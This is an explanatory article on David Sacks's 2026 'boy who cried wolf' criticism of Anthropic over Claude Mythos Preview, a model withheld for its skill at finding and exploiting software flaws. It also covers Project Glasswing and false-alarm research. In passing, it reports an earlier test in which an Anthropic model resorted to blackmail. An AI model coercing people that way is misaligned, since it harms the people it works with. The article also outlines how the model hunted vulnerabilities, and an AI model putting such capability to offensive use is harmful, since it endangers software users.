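# David Sacks's "boy who cried wolf" criticism of Anthropic over Claude Mythos

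## David Sacks, Anthropic and the withheld model Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not offer the model to the public, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days later David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Donald Trump, said that Anthropic was good at releasing products and at scaring people. He warned that the company would face a credibility problem if the dangers it described did not appear, though he also called the hacking threat real. The criticism alludes to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose repeated false alarms led people to ignore him when a wolf came.

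### Sacks's posts

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days and later became a company founder and venture capitalist. He is a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded in 2017, and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast with a national following. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, chose him for a new White House post guiding policy on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*, 2024). "Czar" is an informal Washington term for an official in charge of a single subject.

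Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status that US rules limit to 130 days of work in any 12 months. Only days worked count, so a part-timer can spread them over a much longer period. By September 2025 some members of Congress suspected that he had exceeded the limit, and they sent him a letter asking how many days he had served (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

Much of the press still called Sacks the AI czar in April 2026, but he had left that post two weeks before he criticised Anthropic. On 25 March Trump made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the other members.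 On 26 March Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he was stepping down as czar, Nandita Bose of the news agency Reuters reported. An administration official confirmed this to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

The old title understandably stuck, since the two jobs originally went together. Under the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the czar would also co-chair the council. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, an unnamed senior adviser to the president said that Sacks would keep his old duties and that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". Given Sacks's own statement and the official confirmation, that seems to have been a compliment rather than a job description. By 8 June, Moriarty (2026) was using the past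 tense in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September, Trump said that he would appoint an AI czar, which Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, interpreted as an attempt to smooth over bad publicity for the industry.

On 10 April, Sacks was co-chair of a body that makes recommendations to the president. He no longer ran AI policy from inside the White House, but he had said he would keep helping to advance Trump's policy framework, and the president still listened to him. In May, he, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk led a last-minute push against an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had favoured the testing.

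### His investments

When Sacks entered government, he and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government ethics memo cited in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In June 2025, Axios (2025) described another memo on his holdings in companies that build AI models or run very large data centres. He was apparently selling those too, including stakes in Meta and Musk's xAI, both of which compete with Anthropic.

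Sacks kept many other investments. For Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), NPR reporter Bobby Allyn used public documents to count more than 400 holdings by Sacks and his firm, Craft, in technology companies with ties to AI. The New York Times had put the number at 449 or more, a figure that Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* cited in calling for his resignation. Craft's investments include Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and the defence contractor Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group plainly hostile to him.

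He could keep such holdings because the White House granted him ethics waivers, which permit an official to work on matters that involve his own investments. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. The Times concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). His public filings also leave some doubt about exactly what he sold, according to SFGATE's article on the Times investigation, *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*.

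Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold promising positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Whoever is right about the waivers, an investor with hundreds of AI-related stakes has a reason to dislike warnings that might lead to regulation. That interest is relevant when he calls a warning exaggerated, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

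### Flaws, exploits and patches

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Its April announcement relied on a few computer security terms, and one of its examples is enough to explain most of them.

OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment, has a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. For 27 years, its code for tracking which pieces of a transmission have arrived contained a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let someone misuse the software. An *exploit* is a working way to use such a flaw, which here would be a set of messages that crashes the machine remotely. Because OpenBSD's developers did not know about the flaw, it was a *zero-day*. Mythos Preview found it, Anthropic told the developers, and they issued a *patch*, a correction to the code that fixes the flaw on every machine whose owner installs it.

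Many vulnerabilities never become exploits. Turning a bug into a working attack takes skill and time, which has always slowed attackers down, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* pointed out. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. But Anthropic's researchers did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

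A patch protects only the machines that have it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, says that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that many owners have yet to fix. So a model that writes exploits quickly would be dangerous even if it never discovered a new flaw.

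Whether a company can keep such an ability to itself depends partly on whether it publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private. Customers use the models through online services, and the company can refuse or withdraw access. The parameters of an *open-weight model* are public. Anyone with the hardware can download the model, alter it and run it without sending data back to its maker, as Sacks explained on *All-In* in July 2026, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its parameters.

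### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public but gave it to organisations that could use it for defence. The programme, announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), started with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could scan their own code and open-source code.

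Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The model was a commercial product from the start, though with few customers, because once the credits ran out, participants could keep using it for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text).

Anthropic expected other models to reach a similar level and wanted the owners of the most important software to find and fix their flaws first. Its researchers had been doing the same with open-source programs for several weeks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post from the same day, describes their method. The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model, in a prompt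 of about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before anyone contacted the software's maintainers.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. People were the bottleneck, and by the time Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

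Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted eventually to offer models of the same class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the project had learned and fixed. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, came out with safeguards on 9 June. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

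### What the model had done, and what Anthropic feared

The announcement combined a report and a forecast, and Sacks's criticism bears on them differently.

The report described results Anthropic had already seen in its own tests. The company wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, affecting every leading operating system and browser, and had identified nearly all of them without human steering. It said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. In one test on already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, the model built 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had built two in several hundred attempts,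 although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. The company was most worried by this step from flaw to finished attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

In April, outsiders could check a few cases, including the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, because these had been patched and made public. For most of the rest, readers had to take Anthropic's word, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers exploit it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some unpublished findings, they posted a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later that it already held a given document. They promised to release those documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's makers.

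Human reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The total of "thousands" assumed that the remaining reports would hold up equally well, and the researchers wrote that they could not be certain of this. The sample is decent evidence that the model was not inventing its results, but it is far from confirming thousands of security holes.

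Anthropic wrote that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the "fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe." It also wrote that, without the necessary safeguards, these capabilities "could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive". It did not date or quantify the harm, though it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months.

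Anthropic had a reason to expect the hacking ability to spread. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody had trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking; the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every leading developer is trying to make the same improvements. If this explanation is right, rivals would develop models with the same ability whether or not they intended to, and Anthropic's restraint could delay its spread but not prevent it.

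Carlini and colleagues wrote that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". They also thought the transition might be tumultuous even if the labs were careful.

The researchers were optimistic about the longer run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Defenders now rely on fuzzers to protect major open-source projects, and the researchers expected that defenders would "eventually" rely on language models in the same way.

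## What Sacks said in April 2026 and how he later restated it

Sacks gave his fullest view of Mythos Preview on *All-In*, in an episode recorded on 9 April and released the next day. His posts on X followed. A machine transcript of the episode, StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), does not label the speakers and contains some wrong words. But the moderator, Jason Calacanis, called on each man by name, so there is little doubt who said what about Mythos.

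### The podcast

Calacanis asked Sacks whether China might already have such a model, and whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was right to regulate his own company. Sacks began instead by saying that Anthropic had proved good at two things, releasing products and scaring people. He said it tended to release new models alongside studies of the worst that the technology could lead to. "I'm not saying it's not sincere", he added, but he thought the company had a habit of "using fear as a way to market their new products".

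Sacks asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, for examples of Anthropic using scare tactics, and took the answer as part of his proof of a pattern. This is weak evidence, because anyone who asks for such examples will probably get some, and Sacks did not mention how many Anthropic releases had come without an alarming study.

His favourite example was the blackmail study, a test from about a year earlier in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. Sacks said that the company had prompted the model more than 200 times to get the result it wanted. He argued that if blackmail were likely, people would have seen it by now, because open models had since become as capable. He knew of no such case. Later in the discussion he called the study "embarrassing to the level of being a hoax".

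On hacking, Sacks largely sided with Anthropic. He said that whenever the company frightened people, one had to ask whether the warning was real or a tactic, part of its "chicken little routine". "Are they crying wolf or not?" he asked. He said he would give Anthropic credit in this case because the warning was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as a model gets better at coding, it also gets better at finding bugs and at combining several vulnerabilities into an exploit. Anthropic's researchers had explained Mythos's skill in much the same way.

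Sacks also predicted about six months of catching up, during which AI would expose bugs that had lain dormant for as long as 20 years. He said Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K2 were about six months behind, and he guessed that OpenAI would release something similar to Mythos within weeks. (Outside testers would soon be comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos.) So he thought it made sense to give software companies early access, and he urged everyone in charge of a large code base to use the time to find and patch old flaws. If they all did their job, he did not expect the "doomsday scenario" that he thought Anthropic was portraying. He expected attackers and defenders to settle into a more normal arms race after that.

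That forecast had something Anthropic's warning lacked, which was a date. Six months from the recording would run out in early October.

Sacks spent more than half of this first answer on the hacking threat and what to do about it. When the conversation came back to him, he added that even if the announcement was theatre or fear-mongering, "we have no choice but to take this seriously", because "we can't take the risk". He expected a lot of patches over the next few months and thought they would resolve the problem.

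Sacks was still critical of Anthropic when he made this concession about Mythos. Minutes later, he pressed the panel on whether the company was treating OpenClaw unfairly. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Many of its users had been running it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, but Anthropic had just made them pay by usage while launching its own agent service. Sacks asked whether Anthropic's agent would get a price advantage, and argued that a company supplying more than half of all AI coding output already had a dominant position.

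### The rest of the panel

Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, a guest, gave the warmest defence of Anthropic. He too had an interest, as Calacanis told listeners, because he was an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gerstner said that Anthropic could have released the model at once to get further ahead of its competitors, but that this would have broken "a lot of core things on the internet". He said the company deserved "a ton of credit" for holding back.

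He especially liked that no government had made Anthropic do so. He had sometimes suspected the company of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to favour the firms they are meant to control. This time, he pointed out, Amodei could have called for a government moratorium but had instead brought companies together to fix their software. Gerstner expected OpenAI and Google to handle their next models the same way.

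Chamath Palihapitiya, another of the podcast's hosts, was the most sceptical member of the panel. When Calacanis asked him whether this was the boy who cried wolf or the real deal, he answered that it was "mostly theater". He recalled that in 2019, when Amodei still worked there, OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over fears of spam and misinformation, and that nothing much had come of it. He thought a very sophisticated hacker could already use Opus, a Claude model then on sale, to do what Anthropic described. He argued that if flaws were so easy to find, patching them all would mean shutting down the internet for years, so a few months of early access would achieve little. He guessed that the effort might produce some 10,000 meaningless changes to core internet software. He also thought Anthropic had picked the wrong partners, with no airlines or energy companies among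 them.

These objections support different conclusions. The GPT-2 comparison is a reason to doubt the danger. But if hackers can already do this with an older model, and there are too many flaws to patch, then the danger is real and Project Glasswing is too small to address it. Palihapitiya used these last two points to dispute the warning, although they are objections to Project Glasswing.

Jimmy Wales, the creator of Wikipedia, collected alarmed quotations from 1995 about SATAN, a tool for finding weaknesses in networks. Its release did not bring the predicted disasters. The newsletter writer Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, thought this a fair point but a poor match for AI because of the difference in speed. He wrote that people using ordinary tools can find many of the same flaws, but it often isn't worth their time. It becomes worthwhile if a model can find them a thousand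 times faster. This is also a reply to Palihapitiya's remark about sophisticated hackers, since there are few of them and their time is expensive.

Calacanis conceded that Anthropic might have cried wolf before, but he called this a "code red kind of moment" and wanted AI companies to coordinate with the CIA. So three of the four men took the hacking threat seriously. Sacks agreed with Palihapitiya about Anthropic's marketing and with Gerstner about what to do.

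### The posts on X and the press

On 10 April, the day the episode came out, Sacks made a concession and a complaint in a single post on X. An article on longform.social quoted only the complaint, which included the words "hard to ignore", and cited him as an example of how "not everyone in the security community" saw Mythos as a watershed. Sacks is not part of that community, and on the podcast he had urged every IT department to spend the next few months patching.

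Sacks focused on the fable in a post on X two days later. According to his June account, he wrote on 12 April that a growing number of people were wondering whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf". The credibility warning also comes from his posts on X; he did not make it when the panel discussed Mythos.

Sacks made a weaker claim in the post than a headline saying he had called Anthropic the boy who cried wolf would suggest. He reported that more and more people were wondering about the company, and said it would have a credibility problem if the threats did not materialise. Still, a well-known critic who tells his followers this helps spread that suspicion. He had also asked the question in his own voice on the podcast three days earlier.

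The technology analyst Ben Thompson had already invoked the fable on 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement, when he discussed "The Mythos Wolf" in his newsletter *Stratechery*. According to RDCO's *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a set of notes on that issue, Thompson saw several motives behind the limited release, including genuine security concerns. Sacks later cited Thompson to support his own position. The fable is an awkward choice for a sceptic, though, because the wolf does come in the end. Ingram observed that Thompson was almost the only commentator to remember this. In Ingram's own version, the boy sells shares in the wolf business and offers to manage the townsfolk's wolf problem.

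Sacks returned to the subject in a thread on 30 April and a long post on 17 June. In June he complained that articles had cherry-picked his remarks, and he quoted what he had said on the podcast.

He had a point, and the article on longform.social is one example. Another is Synopstream, an automatic summary of the episode. It reduces his part in the Mythos discussion to an accusation of "scare tactics" and omits his statement that this threat was real. It also presents him and Gerstner as opponents, although both approved of the early-access period. Palihapitiya, who did dismiss the warning, appears mainly as a commentator on the economics of AI. The summary attached to StationLM's transcript is fairer. It calls Sacks's analysis nuanced and attributes the scepticism to Palihapitiya, but it too mentions only what Sacks said about marketing by fear.

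Sacks was partly responsible for this. His attack fit in one sentence, while his concession took several minutes and came with a forecast and advice for IT departments. Readers also knew him as an opponent of Anthropic. In October 2025 he had accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Ingram used that line to introduce Sacks in an article about Mythos, but did not mention what he had said about Mythos.

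When Sacks quoted the podcast in his June post, he also left out the sentence "Are they crying wolf or not?" The shortened quotation no longer shows him raising the question himself, which makes his 12 April post look more like a plain report of other people's doubts. The omission does not reverse his meaning, because he had immediately gone on to say that this warning was more real than not.

By September he was talking about AI fears in harsher terms. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he had suggested someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off new calls for AI reform. That dispute was about AI policy in general. In April he had been willing to suppose that Anthropic was sincere, but that is much harder to suppose if someone orchestrated the resignation.

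### The argument in five claims

Together, his April remarks amount to an argument with five claims. He made the first four on the podcast and the last on X.

1. When Anthropic releases a model, it tends to publish a frightening study as well.
2. Anthropic engineered the blackmail study to get the result it wanted, and nobody has since seen anything like it in ordinary use.
3. Any new warning from Anthropic may therefore be a tactic.
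4. Models that are better at coding are better at hacking, so the warning about Mythos is "more on the real side".
5. If the threats do not materialise, Anthropic will have a credibility problem.

Sacks's general suspicion of Anthropic's warnings is compatible with his accepting this one. He doubts how much Anthropic's word should count as evidence, but he based his acceptance mainly on an argument about coding that would be just as strong if Anthropic had said nothing.

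Probability theory makes the point more exact. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real after a warning equal the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio:

P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

If a company warned only when there was danger, its ratio would be very high and people should believe it at once. The ratio would be one if the company gave the same warnings regardless, and people would learn nothing from them. Sacks in effect put Anthropic's ratio fairly low.

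Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would sound the alarm 90% of the time when a danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not. Each warning would then multiply the odds that the danger was real by 1.5. Someone who had thought a danger only 10% likely would move to about 14% after a warning, and could reasonably dismiss it. Someone who already thought it 80% likely, because of what better coding implies, would move to about 86%. Both distrust Anthropic equally, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different reasons.

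Any improvement in coding should bring some improvement in hacking, but that alone doesn't establish that Mythos Preview could do what only the best human specialists could do before. For that, Sacks still relied on Anthropic, and he cited one of the company's own engineers on stringing vulnerabilities together. His distrust of the company should therefore have lowered his estimate of the size of the threat, even while he accepted that it existed. That is roughly where he ended up, since he believed the bugs were real and needed patching but discounted the doomsday predictions.

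His other reason, that the risk was too great to take, holds even if the warning was unlikely to be true, as long as ignoring it could do much more harm than acting on it. Patching old software is worth doing anyway, so little would be lost if the warning proved false. This reasoning would be much less persuasive if the warning called for something more burdensome, such as a halt to AI development or a licensing system. Gerstner had praised Anthropic for not asking the government for a moratorium, which probably made it easier for Sacks, who disliked the company's influence on regulation, to give it the benefit of the doubt.

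The credibility warning is harder to reconcile with the podcast, where Sacks said that "the fear might end up being a good thing" because it could push companies into fixing their software. He predicted that things would work out fine if they did. The threats would then fail to materialise partly because people had listened to Anthropic. But the condition he set on X makes no exception for harm that patching prevents. If companies fixed their software over the summer and the attacks never came, Anthropic would still have the credibility problem he had warned of, even though his forecast had come true.

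## What it takes for a warning to be a false alarm

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a version of the fable in which the farmers ignore the boy's last call and the wolf eats the whole flock. Its moral is that with liars, "even if they tell the truth, no one believes them".

In the fable, the farmers could see within minutes whether there was a wolf, and the boy knew all along that there wasn't. A company's warning about dangerous software is harder to judge. If a year passes without the harm it warned about, there could be several explanations, and only some of them reflect badly on the company.

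### Lies, mistakes and averted harm

The boy in the fable lied, but a sincere mistake can look the same to the people being warned. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii sent the whole state an alert about an incoming missile. By his own account, he believed that an attack was under way. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for a research centre at University College London, uses that alert as an example of a false alarm.

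An exaggerated warning overstates a real danger. In the argument over Mythos, Jimmy Wales brought up SATAN, a network tool released in 1995. Before its release, one critic quoted by Ingram compared releasing it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Intruders could use the tool to find weak points, but its release did not lead to harm on the scale the comparison suggested.

Other warnings are correct even though the harm never happens. A doctor may warn a patient that stopping a medicine could cause a stroke. If the patient keeps taking it and stays well, the warning's condition was never met. A warning can also prevent the harm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 most computers kept working. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, as they usually do when a precaution succeeds.

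Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist. Lies and honest mistakes fit that definition, and exaggerations partly fit it. The doctor and the programmers did not raise false alarms, though their listeners might still remember their warnings as false alarms.

Members of the public use the term in different senses. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people in US counties with recent tornadoes or tornado warnings what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, whether through a spotter's error or a deliberate lie, and 2% said there was no such thing. So two people can agree that a warning was a false alarm when only one of them is blaming the forecaster. Sacks's talk of crying wolf has the same ambiguity.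 He allowed that Anthropic might be sincere, so he was not quite calling it a liar, and his complaint about marketing by fear is closest to a charge of exaggeration.

Weather forecasters use a simpler definition, in which a false alarm is any warning that no event follows. This works for tornadoes because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado arrives, so observers can check the warning against what happened. But patching software can prevent the attack that a warning predicted, so this definition would count the most useful warnings as false alarms.

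### What "materialise" would have to mean

The US National Weather Service can score its tornado warnings because each one covers a particular area for a particular time. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) counts a warning as false if no tornado occurs, if nobody can confirm one, or if one strikes outside that area or time. Anthropic's April warning set no such limits, and neither did Sacks when he said its credibility depended on whether the threats materialised.

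The threat could materialise in at least three senses. Outsiders could confirm that the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic said. Other developers, including careless ones, could build equally capable models. Attackers could also use such models to do more damage than they would have done anyway. A laboratory can check the model's skill within weeks. Damage takes longer to show up, and it is harder to attribute to the models because the number of attacks changes from year to year for other reasons and attackers seldom say which tools they used.

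Checking whether Anthropic told the truth about its model means looking at the model's skill, but judging Anthropic's forecast also means looking at how much damage resulted. Sacks's word "threats" covers both skill and damage, and a critic could move from one to the other without noticing.

The date on which a warning is judged matters almost as much. Sacks's six-month forecast makes early October 2026 a reasonable first checkpoint. Some commentators judged sooner. In June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, reminded readers that he had told them not to panic, and observed that two months later "the world has not ended". The sociologist Allan Mazur had 30 to 50 years of hindsight when he studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about things such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills. He looked for early signs that separated the true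 warnings from the false ones, and considered, among other things, the biases of each warning's main sponsors.

Two months is too short a time to judge the warning a false alarm, because Anthropic expected the ability to spread to other developers before any harm occurred. Waiting 50 years would be too long, because people have to decide much sooner than that whether to patch a browser.

Marcus's better argument was that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and released a model it had recently called too dangerous. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson also pointed out that Claude Fable 5 had followed Mythos Preview by only two months, and he sympathized with the cynics who regard the company's statements as scare-mongering for marketing.

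Anthropic can answer that its warning was conditional. It had said attacks could become much more frequent without the necessary safeguards, and Fable had safeguards. The strength of this answer depends on how well they worked. If they were strong, the condition was never met, and a peaceful summer is little evidence either way about the warning. If they were as flimsy as "tacked on" suggests, attackers had more or less the model Anthropic had worried about, and a peaceful summer would count against the warning. An equally skilled open-weight model would be a better test, because anyone running it could remove its safeguards.

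Fixing the software raises a similar problem. If "materialise" means that serious attacks happen, and software companies can prevent them by acting on the warning, Anthropic could be proved right only if the companies ignored it.

A fairer test is for engineers to examine the flaws after repairing them and judge what an attacker could have done. Investigators can also compare machines that have the patch with machines that don't. If attackers break into many of the unpatched machines through the same flaw, the danger was real, even if most owners escaped it. A warning that prompts repairs can pass either test.

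The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows what they leave open. The patch removed a real weakness, and nobody can say whether it prevented an attack.

Mackie compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison works for a single warning, but applying it to every warning would excuse too much. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain every day for a month and it stays dry, anyone who kept count can show that the forecasts were wrong. That check requires a stated probability, or at least a series of similar warnings. Anthropic's statement that the consequences "could be severe" includes no probability to check.

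### What a doubtful warning is worth

Bayes' rule can also show how much a bad reputation reduces the credibility of a company's warning, and how much of that credibility an independent test can restore. The numbers in this example are again invented.

Imagine 1,000 occasions on which an AI company might warn of a danger, and suppose that the danger is real on 300 of them. The prior chance of a real threat is therefore 30%. The company warns 95% of the time when the threat is real, which makes 285 correct warnings. It also warns 60% of the time when there is no threat, which makes 420 false ones. Someone who hears a warning knows only that it is one of these 705, and the chance that it is a correct one is

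285 ÷ (285 + 420) ≈ 40%

So even this company's warning should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of a real threat from 30% to 40%, and it would be wrong to treat the warning as proof that there is no threat.

Suppose the company is more careful and warns on only 10% of the occasions without a threat. It issues 70 false warnings instead of 420, and the chance that a given warning is true rises to 285 ÷ 355, or about 80%. The wording of the warning and the facts about the danger might be identical in both cases. The difference of 40 percentage points comes entirely from how often the company warns when there is no threat, and it is a fair measure of how much a credibility problem weakens a warning.

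Outside evidence can make up most of the loss. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the model and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. The odds after the alarmist company's warning were 285 to 420. The test result raises them to 2,850 to 420, a chance of about 87%. For the careful company, the same result raises the chance from 80% to about 98%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 11, so trust in the company matters much less when there is a good independent test. But the laboratory can't rely on the company's own account of what the model did, because that would partly count the same evidence twice.

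A precaution can be worth taking even if the harm has only a 40% chance of happening. The test is whether it costs less than the *expected loss* it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose repairing a program costs $1 million and an attack on it would cost $10 million. At 40%, the expected loss is $4 million, so the repair is worth buying even if it prevents only half of such attacks, because it would still avoid $2 million in losses on average.

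In this example, the repair is worth its cost whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, assuming it works. The owner should therefore have made it at the original 30%, before the company said anything, so the argument about the company's honesty doesn't affect that decision. The argument would matter for a precaution costing $6 million, which is too expensive if the chance of an attack is 40% but worthwhile if it is 80%.

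The farmers in the fable were right to lower their opinion of the boy, but they should still have checked for the wolf, since walking up the hill took little effort and the wolf could take every sheep they had. Thompson, who had recalled that the wolf does come, still granted in that week's round-up with Sharp that Anthropic's history gave people reason to be cynical. Ingram remarked ironically that it must have comforted the villagers to have been right about the boy while the wolf ate their sheep. He thought that Anthropic could be overselling its model and that the model could still be dangerous. He concluded that perhaps there was no wolf of the kind the boy described, but that it was still a good idea to protect the sheep.

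Thompson and Ingram concluded from the fable's ending only that a warner's bad record is a poor reason to leave the flock unguarded. The ending doesn't prove that the danger Anthropic warns of is real, because the storyteller chose to have the wolf come, and many real-life warnings have turned out to be false.

The US National Weather Service made the same appeal to sceptics before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. It asked people in the storm's path who thought the forecasts were exaggerated to "please err on the side of caution", which they could do without trusting the forecasters. Sandy killed 285 people in seven countries, according to Mackie.

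### Whether people stop listening

Sacks's warning about credibility assumes that false alarms make people pay less attention. That sounds obvious, but researchers have had trouble confirming it.

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the question in a laboratory by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Volunteers received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and behaviour were related, so in his next experiment he used the instructions to control when people could act. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility. The set-up gives an experimenter unusual control, but a volunteer waiting for a shock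 has little else to think about, unlike someone who hears a siren while making dinner.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different *false-alarm ratios*, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes, it found that a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These effects are large, and the study is the best evidence that crying wolf leads to deaths. The evidence is indirect because casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

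Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by telephoning households within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asking what people had done. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Their odds of doing so were about 2% lower for each extra percentage point in the ratio.

Yet the same people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false. It is hard to see how people could lose faith because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. The false alarms may have affected them even though they didn't keep count, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Only 11% of the households in the sample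 took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the false-alarm records for each person's county. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, though 44% said they would be more critical. They reported mainly relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning itself. People may overstate how well they respond to warnings in a survey like this, but the telephone study that reached the opposite conclusion has the same problem.

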